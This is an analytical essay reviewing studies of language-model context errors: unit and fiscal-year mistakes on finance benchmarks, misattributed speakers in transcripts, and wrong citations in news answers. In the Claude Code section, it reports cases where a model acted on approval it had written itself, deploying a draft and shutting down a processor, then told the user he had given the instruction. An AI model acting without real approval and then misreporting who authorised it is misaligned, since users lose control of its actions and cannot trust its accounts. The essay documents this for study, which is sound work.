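In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions closer to an analyst's work than copying one number from a page. They split 2,472 SEC filings, made by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025, into 15,311 passages. A model wrote questions and answers, two models filtered them, and people reviewed the rest until they had 7,500. A third of the questions concern details in one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years.

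The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers when the researchers supplied the right passages:

| | Details | Comparison | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |

These percentages make the models look less accurate than they were, because an answer that omitted one essential point counted as only partly correct. On the questions about details, 1,036 of GPT-5's answers were partly correct and 384, about 15 percent of the total, were wrong. In a smaller follow-up test where a search program had to find the passages, no model got more than 26.2 percent of the questions fully right on any task, mainly because the search missed the evidence.

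Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures into 13 types in four groups. One group covers retrieval, and another covers faults in the answer itself, such as invented facts and contradictions. A third covers misunderstood questions and information lost in a long context. The fourth is specific to finance and has four types:

- numerical precision, which includes rounding mistakes and confusing percent with basis points
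- units and scales, which includes taking millions for billions, a ratio for an absolute value, or one currency for another
- time mismatch, such as using the wrong fiscal year or giving an annual figure for a quarter
- computation logic, where the model starts from the right figures and calculates wrongly.

On questions about change over time, time mismatches made up 5.0 percent of the errors, a larger share than on the other two tasks. Invented trends made up 8.4 percent, and misreading the intent of the question 35.4 percent. In one time mismatch, a model found the right two percentages for a company's revenue by region, 70 and 65, but swapped their years. This is like losing a unit, except that the model lost track of a date.

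The finance-trained models made fewer precision, unit and calculation errors than general open models when combining several documents, but they answered only 1.3 percent of the comparison questions correctly. Financial training seems to help a model handle figures but not compare them across companies.

The grading method limits what these shares can show. The three models acting as judges saw a reference answer and a list of key points but not the filing, and were told not to penalise extra information. If a model added a figure in the wrong unit that the reference answer didn't mention, the judges had no way to notice. But an error type counted if even one judge named it, which could inflate the totals.

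The share of errors that involve units also depends on which other errors are possible. Each of Nandula's questions has a single number as its answer, and the quotation check removes many other mistakes, so unit errors make up most of what is left. Long comparisons can go wrong in many more ways. Nandula's 57 percent is therefore a good guide for extracting figures from tables, but not for financial analysis in general.

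### The wrong fiscal year

More capable models also confuse periods. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, wrote 500 questions that each ask for one number, such as a company's inventories at the end of 2020. They gave the questions to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, either with web search only or with access to a financial database as well. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and so have an interest in showing that it helps. With the models' reasoning modes switched on, the percentages of right answers were:

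| | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 | 90.6 |

Claude's low score without the database came from its search tool, not from confusion over units. The tool returned only short extracts instead of full pages, and Claude gave up on 55 percent of the questions. All three companies have released stronger models since, but these scores still show which mistakes remain once an agent has good data.

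The agents made 501 errors across all the setups with the database. Of these, 43 percent came from using the wrong period, 17 percent from the wrong data series, 10 percent from the wrong field (including misread currencies), and 7 percent from the wrong sign. In the best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, the wrong period caused 29 of the 46 errors.

Many of these mistakes came from how fiscal years are labeled. Daloopa's database labels a fiscal year running from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but the agents assumed it would be 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95 percent of questions correctly for companies whose fiscal year ends in December. For companies outside the United States with a March year-end, which is common in Japan, it answered 64.7 percent correctly, although there were only 17 such questions.

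Agents made similar mistakes with forecasts. One question asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021 for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. The right answer was $56.5 million. The database files forecasts under the period in which the company made them, but agents looked under the quarter being forecast and found $60 million, from a later announcement. The two figures differ by only 6 percent, so the wrong one doesn't look suspicious.

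Many of these are not context errors by the definition used here, because the agents lacked information they needed. The descriptions of the database tools didn't explain how the database labels years or files forecasts. Kim and Huang expect that better descriptions could prevent most of the remaining errors without changing the models.

### Unfamiliar currencies

A model can also misread an amount when the currency is written right beside it. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,198 school mathematics problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They changed currencies, names, foods, places and other cultural details but kept every number and solution step the same. They gave each problem to 14 models three times and counted a model as solving it only if all three of its answers were right.

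Accuracy fell by between 0.3 percentage points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 5.9, for Llama-3.1-8B. Some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourde as 1 gourde, although they handled 0.1 US dollars correctly. The researchers suggest that the models had rarely seen decimal amounts in gourdes, because inflation has made such small sums unusual. If so, what the models had learned about how people normally write the currency overrode the number in the problem.

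Currency probably explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy. Unit and currency errors made up 3.95 percent of 18,887 wrong answers, including those to the original problems. Faulty reasoning made up 54.7 percent and miscalculation 34.5 percent. Unfamiliar family terms, such as the Pakistani word "jija" in place of "wife", caused slightly more errors than currencies did. A model classified the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of only 50 cases. The tested models are also old, and the accuracy of the strongest ones hardly fell.

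The gourde example suggests that a model may misread an unusual amount in a financial report as one more typical for the currency, even when the table is clear.

### How grading can hide a wrong unit

A benchmark score depends on how the grader treats units. FinRetrieval uses GPT-5.2 as its grader, which is instructed to extract the number from the answer, work out the sign, remove the commas and convert the unit before comparing. It therefore accepts "13.359 million" for "13,359 thousand", and if the scale is wrong, it has to note the difference, such as a factor of 1,000. Kim and Huang reviewed 524 answers that the grader had marked wrong and found that 13 were right. They didn't check the answers it had marked right, so it isn't known how many answers with wrong units it accepted.

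Other graders are stricter. The finance grading instructions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) give no credit for the unit if it is wrong or ambiguous. If the question asks for millions of dollars, the right amount in another unit generally isn't acceptable. If a question asks for Orrin's revenue in thousands of euros and the model correctly answers "€48.2 million", FinRetrieval's grader would accept the answer, but the stricter one would mark down the unit. A model that reads units equally well on two benchmarks can therefore get different scores.

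Tolerance for small differences can hide currency errors. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on financial calculations such as compound interest. Templates supply all the numbers, so the models don't have to read a document. GPT-4.1 did best, with about 85 percent of final answers right. The researchers accept any number within 5 percent of the correct one and note that auditors commonly treat differences below 5 to 10 percent of a base figure, such as earnings, as unimportant.

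A percentage tolerance is reasonable for rounding, but it would be risky if a grader applied it to figures from documents. If a model reports €48.2 million as "$48.2 million" when the exchange rate is $1.10 per euro, the answer fails a 5 percent tolerance but passes a 10 percent one. At $1.04 per euro, the answer is only 3.8 percent too low and passes both. A safer grader would check the currency and unit before allowing for rounding.

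Even with careful grading, a single accuracy figure is of little use for detecting unit errors. An agent that answers 90 percent of 500 questions correctly gets 50 wrong, and its score is the same whether those 50 answers are off by 6 percent or by a factor of a million.

### What helps

The simplest remedy is to put the unit beside every number. Before the model reads Orrin's table, software can replace "48,200" with "€48,200 thousand", so that the model no longer has to connect the cell to a distant heading. But the software has to handle exceptions. Many tables are in thousands "except per-share amounts", and software that ignored this would turn earnings of €1.25 per share into €1.25 thousand.

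The indirect evidence for this remedy is mixed. Sentences usually give the scale beside the number, as in "$3.2 billion". Yet Nandula's models answered only 41.4 percent of questions about numbers in sentences correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for current-period figures in the main financial statements. The models may have had other difficulties, such as choosing between several numbers in a sentence, but a nearby unit didn't guarantee a right answer. The misread amounts in gourdes also had their currency beside them.

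Typed fields go further by storing each part of a figure's meaning separately. In XBRL, Orrin's revenue would be a value of 48,200,000 with the currency EUR and the period 2025, so its meaning wouldn't depend on a table heading. XBRL International's *Unit declarations* advises data designers to use one type for money and another for percentages, which helps software distinguish amounts from ratios. FinRetrieval fits the idea that structured data prevents scale errors, since Kim and Huang's breakdown of the agents' mistakes has no category for scale errors. But they didn't test this directly, and some scale errors may be among the 20 percent of mistakes they classed as "other".

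The tagged fields in a company's filing can themselves be wrong. In early 2015, Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year end XBRL filings* reported that scale errors, such as entering 325 million as 325,000, were the most common problem in the tagged data. A model that read such a field accurately would repeat the company's mistake.

Asking a model to fill in typed fields is less effective than giving it typed data. Nandula's models had to state the scale in a separate field, but scale and unit errors were still the most common kind. Requiring the field makes a model state a scale, but doesn't ensure that the scale is correct. The field does let a program check the stated scale against the tags, where tags exist.

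Doing calculations in code prevents arithmetic mistakes but not reading mistakes. If a model enters Orrin's revenue as 48.2 and the broker's forecast as 56, a program will calculate growth of 16 percent even if the amounts are in different currencies. Code helps more if each amount includes its currency, because the program can then block division of dollars by euros until someone supplies an exchange rate, but the model still has to enter the right currency.

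In Nandula's experiments, all five ranked models that could reason at length before answering gave fewer wrong answers that passed the checks when they did so. The improvement was statistically significant for four of them. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave 112 such answers at low reasoning effort and 56 at high effort. Reasoning at length produced 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B reduced its number of such answers from 36 to 16, but its overall accuracy fell from 82.7 to 74.6 percent, largely because it often reached the length limit before finishing.

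A second check can catch a unit that the model missed. In *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 150 questions about SEC filings, and a judge reviewed the answers and could trigger another attempt. In one example, the model ignored the words "in millions", the judge flagged the error, and the second attempt was right. The paper describes the first answer as off by a factor of 1,000, but dropping "in millions" makes it off by a factor of a million.

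The same system had a check that could reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Part of its judge was a program that required every number in the answer to appear in the supplied text, so it rejected "$394.3 billion" if the filing said "$394,300 million". It would 
accept the wrong answer "€48,200", because 48,200 is in Orrin's table, and reject the right answer, "€48.2 million". When the researchers removed the program, the system's score rose from 31 to 32 percent, which could be due to chance. They also found that further attempts helped complete partial answers but didn't make the numbers more accurate.

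Nandula saw a similar effect when models got a second try after failing the quotation check. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed the checks never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, 16 of which became wrong answers that passed. A model can pass the quotation check by finding a line that contains its wrong number.

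Models may also be poor at noticing mistakes of any kind in financial documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), the best model, GPT-4o, which is now old, had an F1 score of 48.3 percent. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. For errors that require reasoning, such as a sentence that contradicts a table, the score was 38.0 percent. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) presents a test closer to the problem discussed here, which includes financial statements with numbers of the wrong magnitude.

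Nandula proposes a stricter check in which the model would have to quote the column heading, the statement of units and the line with the number, and a program would verify that they belong together. For Orrin's revenue, the model would have to quote "€ thousands" along with "48,200", and the program could multiply by 1,000 itself. If no statement of units had reached the model, the missing quotation would reveal the gap before anyone used the number.

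## Crediting words to the wrong speaker

The meaning of a statement in a meeting transcript depends on who said it, much as the meaning of a number in a table depends on its unit. If a model credits Brandt's warning about Orrin's largest customer to Adler, the finance director, its output makes Adler seem worried about sales, when Adler expects them to grow. The mistake is easy to miss because the warning itself is in the transcript.

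A statement in a transcript can be far from its speaker's name, because the name usually appears only once, at the start of a turn that may run for several paragraphs. Speakers also mention one another, so the name nearest to a statement may be someone else's.

### Searching for failures in meeting assistants

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi et al., 2026) tested three models, all now old, as meeting assistants that answer questions about a transcript: GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The transcripts came from six product design meetings, six research meetings and eight parliamentary sessions.

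Most answers to a fixed list of questions would have been right, so the researchers built a search that learns which kinds of question cause trouble. Each round has five steps:

1. A planner, which never sees the transcript, reads the results of earlier rounds and picks ten tasks to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order.
2. A generator reads the transcript and writes a question for each task.
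3. A checker rejects questions that the transcript can't answer or that a participant wouldn't naturally ask.
4. The assistant answers.
5. A judge, which sees only the transcript, the question and the answer, scores the answer for faithfulness and completeness from 1 to 5.

A score of 3 or lower on either scale counts as a finding. The search runs for 20 rounds, which limits it to 200 questions about each transcript. Every part except the assistant runs on GPT-5.2.

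To help the planner choose, a program gives each kind of task the score

average success + √(ln N / k),

where N is the number of questions so far and k is the number that tested this kind of task. A finding counts as a success and a near miss as half of one. After 100 questions, a task tried four times gets a bonus of 1.07 and one tried 25 times gets 0.43, so neglected tasks rise up the list. In a comparison on five transcripts, the full search produced findings on 7.1 percent of questions. Replacing the planner with random choices lowered this to 2.9 percent, but removing the formula lowered it only to 6.2 percent, which could be due to chance.

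### Eight types of failure

The search produced 1,049 findings, and a model sorted all but one of them into eight types:

| Type | Percent of findings | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3 | Turns a vague remark into a definite claim |
| Unjustified quantification | 16.9 | Gives an exact count or a complete list without support |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0 | Credits a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong participant |
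| Overstated finality | 13.4 | Reports a tentative discussion as a decision |
| Fabricated action items | 10.4 | Invents tasks, owners or deadlines |
| False order of events | 8.6 | Gets wrong who spoke first or when something happened |
| Mischaracterized intent | 4.0 | Gives a participant the wrong reason for a view |
| Unsupported list of participants | 3.3 | Names or counts the people in a discussion without support |

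Speaker misattribution accounts for 168 of the 1,049 findings. This 16.0 percent is a share of the failures that the search found, and it does not mean that 16 percent of answers or summaries name the wrong speaker. A rough rate per question comes from multiplying each model's finding rate by its share of misattributions:

| | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per 100 questions | 5.2 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
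| Misattributions, percent of findings | 10.7 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Misattributions per 100 questions | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Misattribution made up less than twice as large a share of GPT-4.1-mini's findings as of GPT-5.2-chat's, but GPT-4.1-mini made the mistake about five times as often per question. Shares can also differ when the rates per question are about the same. Fabricated action items made up 15.8 percent of GPT-5.2-chat's findings and 8.3 percent of GPT-4.1's, yet both models invented them on about 0.8 percent of questions. The rates per question are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the search favored difficult questions.

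GPT-5.2-chat failed more often on the product design meetings, which had four speakers each, than on the parliamentary sessions, which had up to 105. Its finding rate over all eight types was 7.0 percent for the design meetings and 3.4 percent for the parliamentary sessions. In parliament people take turns and speak formally, whereas in a design meeting they change the subject quickly and leave much unsaid.

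### Can a judge recognize a wrong speaker?

The 168 misattributions are a model's judgments, and no person checked each one. To test the judge, Khairy and colleagues took 239 answers it had rated as good and had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each. The judge caught only 44 of 56 changed numbers but 93 of 95 swapped speakers, which suggests that it misses few obvious speaker swaps.

It doesn't measure false alarms. In a separate set of 90 answers, 85 percent of those the judge flagged were faulty, according to ratings by another company's model. But two-thirds of the answers in that set were deliberately weak or damaged. False alarms tend to make up a larger share of what a judge flags when most answers are good, as they were in the search itself. Some of the 168 may therefore be correct attributions.

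In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people look for the errors instead. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, summarized 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and two annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. In the paper's example of misattribution, the person says that a steak and mushroom recipe sounds very yummy, but the summary attributes this opinion to the assistant.

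In 24 percent of the summaries, the annotators found words credited to the wrong speaker, turns in the wrong order, or both, so the rate for misattribution alone is at most 24 percent. This is a rate per summary and can't be compared with the 16.0 percent above, but it is still high for conversations with only two speakers and at most 20 turns.

Another 20.8 percent figure concerns summaries that drop the speaker and present a claim as fact. For example, a summary of the Orrin meeting might state that the largest customer may leave, without mentioning that this is Brandt's opinion. Ramnath and colleagues consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but a reader who doesn't know the source of a warning can't judge how seriously to take it.

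The researchers also asked four models to detect the errors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. For misattributed speakers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9 percent, GPT-5 70.8 percent, and the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-32B, 58.7 percent. These scores are much lower than 93 out of 95, partly because the measures differ and probably also because errors a summarizer makes naturally are harder to spot than errors planted on purpose.

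### Wrong names in the transcript itself

Speech-to-text software can attach the wrong name to a speaker's words before a language model reads the transcript. If the transcript lists Brandt's warning under Adler's name, a model that credits it to Adler follows its context correctly, and the error is in the transcript.

Such errors are common in difficult recordings. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested eight transcription systems on office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and dinner parties, all recorded with a single distant microphone. People talked over one another in about 30 percent of the office speech. Missing, wrong and added words counted as errors, including correct words credited to the wrong person, and systems had to give each person the same identity across recordings. The best system, built by the researchers' company,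 Foyer, made errors averaging 47 percent of the number of words spoken, and the next best averaged 55 percent. Speaker errors are only part of these totals.

### How a model ties an item to its owner

To credit a statement correctly, a model has to bind it to a speaker. Experiments on binding use texts much simpler than meeting transcripts. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the open model LLaMA-30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked it which city each person lived in.

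For each token, a model computes lists of numbers called activations. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that these contain a tag, which they call a binding ID, as well as the item itself:

activation for "Alice" = Alice + person tag 1

activation for "France" = France + country tag 1

Bob and Thailand have tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

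The researchers tested this by running the model on a second text about other people and countries, then copying the activations for that text's first country over those for "France". When asked about Alice, the model then favored the answer for the copied country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. The copied activations therefore carried both the new country and a link to whichever person came first.

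Next, they changed only the tags. They estimated the difference between tag 2 and tag 1 by averaging over many texts, added it to the activations for France, and subtracted it from those for Thailand. This should swap the two tags and leave the countries unchanged. Accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When the researchers swapped the people's tags as well, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

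*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses this method. It swaps the tags at the name in the question and checks whether the answer switches to the other pair.

Tags can also be too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the two tags close together, accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between two people. A model that has to track many speakers could confuse them for the same reason.

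### More names, weaker links

With only two or three pairs, a model can rely on their order. In longer lists it also needs the look-up and the direct pointer that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified. They combined the three methods in a formula for how strongly the model favors the answer from group i:

score(i) = a · bell(i − p) + b · [i = l] + c · [i = r]

Here p is the group that order suggests, l is the group the look-up finds, and r is the group the pointer indicates. Each bracket is 1 if the equation in it is true and 0 otherwise. The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle, where it also gives weight to neighboring groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for a small Gemma model had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's real output, compared with 0.44 for predictions from order alone.

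Whether a question asks for the speaker or the words also matters. A transcript puts the name before the words, so a model's activations for "Brandt" can't include information about the warning that follows. In the researchers' lists, the model relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its group, as it does for "Who warned about the customer?", and mainly on the look-up when the answer came last, as it does for "What did Brandt say?"

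Filler sentences between the groups weakened the links further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, order gave almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the look-up also had less influence. Real meetings contain plenty of text between relevant remarks.

### Links that a model stores but doesn't use

A model that answers wrongly may still hold the right pairing in its activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models lists of eight pairs, each joining a noun to an action, and asked for one of the actions. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the right action from a model's activations. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right action 29 percent of the time for the median model, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess among the eight.

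In a similar task, the researchers shifted the activations towards the probe's reading whenever that reading differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, so at least some of the errors came from failing to use a stored link. The shift also turned 3 to 36 percent of right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. All these models were small, and the most accurate made too few mistakes for the researchers to analyze.

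Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found another kind of unused information. When Qwen3-32B read a description of Bob after one of Alice, its activations for Bob's description also held Alice's traits in a separate "slot". The model used this slot to work out who came after Alice, but not who was tall.

This may explain why many models struggle when two people share one object. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked what Bob prepares, and much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Meeting notes often combine facts in the harder way, as in "Adler proposed and Brandt opposed the price rise", so splitting such sentences could help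 weaker models.

### When a model takes its own words for the user's

A chat is also a transcript, with the model as one of the speakers. The software around the model, called the harness, joins the messages into one text and labels each as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The labels matter most for agents, because an agent may act on a sentence if the user wrote it.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code in January 2026 to list the five worst errors in a draft article. The model listed five typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the model replied that Dwyer had written the message. In a second case, it asked whether to continue an incomplete search for flights and then answered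 itself, "That's enough, thanks!"

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other users in April. In one, the model wrote an instruction to shut down an expensive processor and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked whether to save its progress and treated its own question as approval.

Dwyer thought the harness had labeled the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the model was so sure, but its confidence is weak evidence because models are often confident when they are wrong. If Dwyer is right, the model read its context correctly, but if the labels were correct, it misjudged who was speaking, which is a context error. Screenshots can't settle the question because they show what the interface displayed, not the labeled text the model received.

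After the April article spread, readers reported similar behavior with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. A fault in Claude Code alone can't explain those reports. Dwyer also noted that the problem seemed to appear when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. The model may confuse speakers in long texts, but a software fault is also possible, because agents often replace earlier messages with a summary at that point, and the summary can obscure who wrote what.

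Other research shows that a model can misjudge who wrote a message even when the message is labeled correctly. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that some models, though not all, internally mark their own messages. When the researchers added this mark to a user's message, the model claimed the message as its own. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, reports a finding that models judge where a text came from partly by its style and not only by its label. For example, "That's enough, thanks!" sounds more like a user than an assistant.

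Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments suggest another possible cause. In conversations, Qwen3-32B used one slot for earlier information from the current speaker, whether user or assistant, and had no fixed slot for either. A model that works this way might assign old remarks to the wrong side if it lost track of whose turn it was, although nobody has shown that this happened in Claude Code.

That April, Anthropic did attribute complaints about Claude Code's quality to three faults in the harness and none in the models, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. One fault, which began on March 26, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and made the model forgetful and repetitive. It began too late to explain Dwyer's January cases, and Anthropic's report covered complaints about quality in general, not Dwyer's account.

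### Checking who said it

A quotation check like the one Nandula used for numbers could catch some misattributed remarks from transcripts if it also compared the name on the quoted turn with the name in the answer. If the model credited Brandt's warning to Adler, the names would differ. The check would be less useful for answers that combine several remarks, and it couldn't correct a transcript that has the wrong name.

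Agents need a check on the target of an action before they take it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), agents always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong target, such as by emailing the wrong Alex. Rules that took the target into account before allowing an action prevented these mistakes in the researchers' tests.

A harness could similarly accept approvals only through a button that the model can't press. The words "Please deploy" would then have no effect, whoever wrote them. Dwyer objects that advice to limit an agent's access misses the point, because the real fault is confusion over who said what. A button wouldn't fix that confusion, but it would have kept the draft offline until Dwyer had seen the typos.

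## Crediting claims to the wrong source in answers with citations

Many assistants add links to their answers so that readers can check them. A link can point to the wrong source even when the claim is right, as when a model cites Orrin's annual report for the broker's revenue forecast. A reader who follows the link may conclude that the assistant made the figure up, and a reader who doesn't may think the forecast is Orrin's own.

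### How 22 broadcasters graded news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized one of the largest tests of how assistants use sources. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and some added their own, for a total of more than 3,000 answers. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

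Journalists graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. Of the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

The assistants differed mainly in their sourcing (percent of answers):

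| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of its answers. Including Gemini raised the overall rate of significant sourcing issues from about 18 percent to 31 percent.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it named a source that was wrong or that the reader couldn't check. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC.

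The test may have encouraged these errors. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to requests for a broadcaster's material by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. People who don't ask for a particular publisher might see fewer such errors. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, since they were judging how other companies' products handled their journalism.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's samples, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues hardly changed, at about 47 percent, while the other three assistants' rates fell to between 10 and 15 percent.

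The EBU's October 2025 percentages are a poor guide to current assistants because, in the BBC's part of the test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television still quoted the October figures in July 2026, in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

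### Fourteen sourcing errors

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the problems that the journalists found and lists 14 sourcing errors in five groups. The last column below shows whether each group fits the definition of a context error.

| Group | Errors | Context error? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; no source for a key claim | No, because the answer makes no false statement about the context |
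| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant; too many or too few; out of date; wrong kind, such as satire; poor editorial control; partisan | Rarely, because the search limits which pages the model can cite |
| No support | The source does not contain or support the claim | Yes, if the model had received the source |
| Hard to check | Behind a paywall or in another language; invented link | Only the invented link, if the model presents it as a page it received |
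| Misleading attribution | Wrongly denying that a publisher covered the topic; naming a publisher without linking to its content; presenting a news agency's text as a publisher's own | Depends on what the search returned |

### What the 31 percent includes

The study's figure for sourcing problems combines several kinds of failure:

- **The search never found the right page.** Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla, although it had. If the search returned no RTP articles, this began as a retrieval failure, and the model should have replied only that it had found none.
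- **The model had the page but credited another source.** Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France program almost word for word but linked to a video from The Telegraph, which contained none of the quoted material. Gemini had probably received the program's text, so this was probably a context error.
- **The cited page doesn't support the claim.** ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that one of its reporters had written about Orbán weakening the judiciary. The cited article doesn't mention this. If ChatGPT had received the article, it misreported its context.
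- **There is no citation.** Copilot answered the German broadcaster DW's question about Orbán without giving any sources. This makes the answer hard to check but is not a context error.

The journalists saw the answers and links but not the text each assistant had received, so they couldn't separate these causes. About 280 of Gemini's answers had no direct link, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing citations matter. If the journalists rated all of them as significant sourcing issues, they would make up a third of the total.

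Context errors are clearest when the cited page contains the right answer. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The page it cited correctly attributes these words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. An outside tester still can't be certain that the model misread its context, because a search tool may pass it only an extract of the page, without the speaker's name.

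A similar example from Norway is easier to judge because the assistant's answer contradicted material it displayed. Perplexity told the broadcaster NRK that it was providing search results because NRK hadn't covered the earthquake in Myanmar, but those results included NRK's own pages.

### Finding the source of a quotation

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so the task was feasible.

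When the tools couldn't identify an article, they often guessed instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of articles on other websites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

Most of these mistakes are probably not context errors. An excerpt usually doesn't name its publisher, so a tool that fails to find the article lacks the information it needs. Some publishers also blocked AI companies' crawlers, which may have left a tool with only a copy on another site. If the tool cites that copy, it accurately reports where it found the text, although the original publisher gets no credit. The Tow Center's test therefore mainly measures how well tools search and whether they guess. The EBU study is more relevant to context errors because in many of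 its examples the assistant had found a suitable page.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures help to distinguish missing citations from wrong ones. Citation recall is the share of claims that have enough support in the documents cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany:

citation recall = claims with full support from their citations / all claims that need a citation

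citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

If a claim needs two documents, a citation to either one counts as supporting it. Suppose that a model makes five claims about Orrin, with six citations:

| Claim | Cited documents | Citations that support it | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was €48.2 million in 2025 | Report | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Orrin corrected its operating profit from €5.1 million to €4.7 million | Report, correction | 2 of 2 | Yes |
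| A broker forecasts revenue of $56 million for 2026 | Report | 0 of 1 | No |
| Brandt warns that the largest customer may leave | Transcript, broker's note | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Adler expects sales to grow | None | None | No |

The claim about the corrected profit needs both documents because the correction gives the new number and the report gives its unit. All five claims are true, but their citations fully support only three, so citation recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 67 percent.

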